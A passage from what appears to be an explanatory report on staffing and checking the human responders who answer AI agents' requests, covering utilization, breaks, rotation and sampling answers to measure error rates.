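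Kc and Terwiesch argue against running services close to full capacity for long periods, because overwork may cancel the savings. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* estimates that bringing in flexible staff when occupancy is high could have saved the hospitals it studied up to $138 million over 23 months. Neither source gives a safe utilization level for people who answer AI agents' requests.

Queueing theory predicts that responders work longer between free spells as utilization rises. In the running example, a responder at 80% utilization works for an average of 30 minutes between free spells, which average 7.5 minutes. At 95%, the average stretch of work is two hours. Some stretches last much longer than average, so free time alone doesn't guarantee a break when someone needs one.

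Scheduled breaks need cover. If the single responder takes 10 minutes off every hour, 48 minutes of work must fit into 50, and utilization rises to 96%. In the ten-person pool, the same breaks leave an average of 8.3 people to handle a load of 8, so the organisation would need twelve people to keep ten on duty.

Rotation moves people to other work before they tire. The hospital transporters' slowdown suggests testing shifts of under four hours, but pushing beds is physical work, and people who judge requests may tire at a different rate. An organisation could assign shifts of different lengths at random and compare error rates on similar requests.

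### Measuring answers as well as waits

On a dashboard that records only waiting times, hurried answers and switched-off approvals look like improvements. He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much work people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also recommend deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer see.

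The help request log should record the queue length when the responder opened each request, how long they spent on it and how busy they had been over the previous few hours. A second person can then check a random sample of answers without knowing whether they came from a quiet or a busy period. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 4% to 8% takes about 550 checked answers from each type of period, with the same risks of a false alarm and a missed difference as in the earlier comparison of responders.

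The ten-person pool answers 640 requests in an eight-hour day. If it checks one answer in ten, split equally between quiet and busy periods, it has enough data after about 17 working days. If each check takes 6 minutes, the checks add 0.8 erlangs to the load, as much as the returned answers in the earlier example. The pool needs an eleventh responder while the checks continue, or the checks will lengthen the queue.
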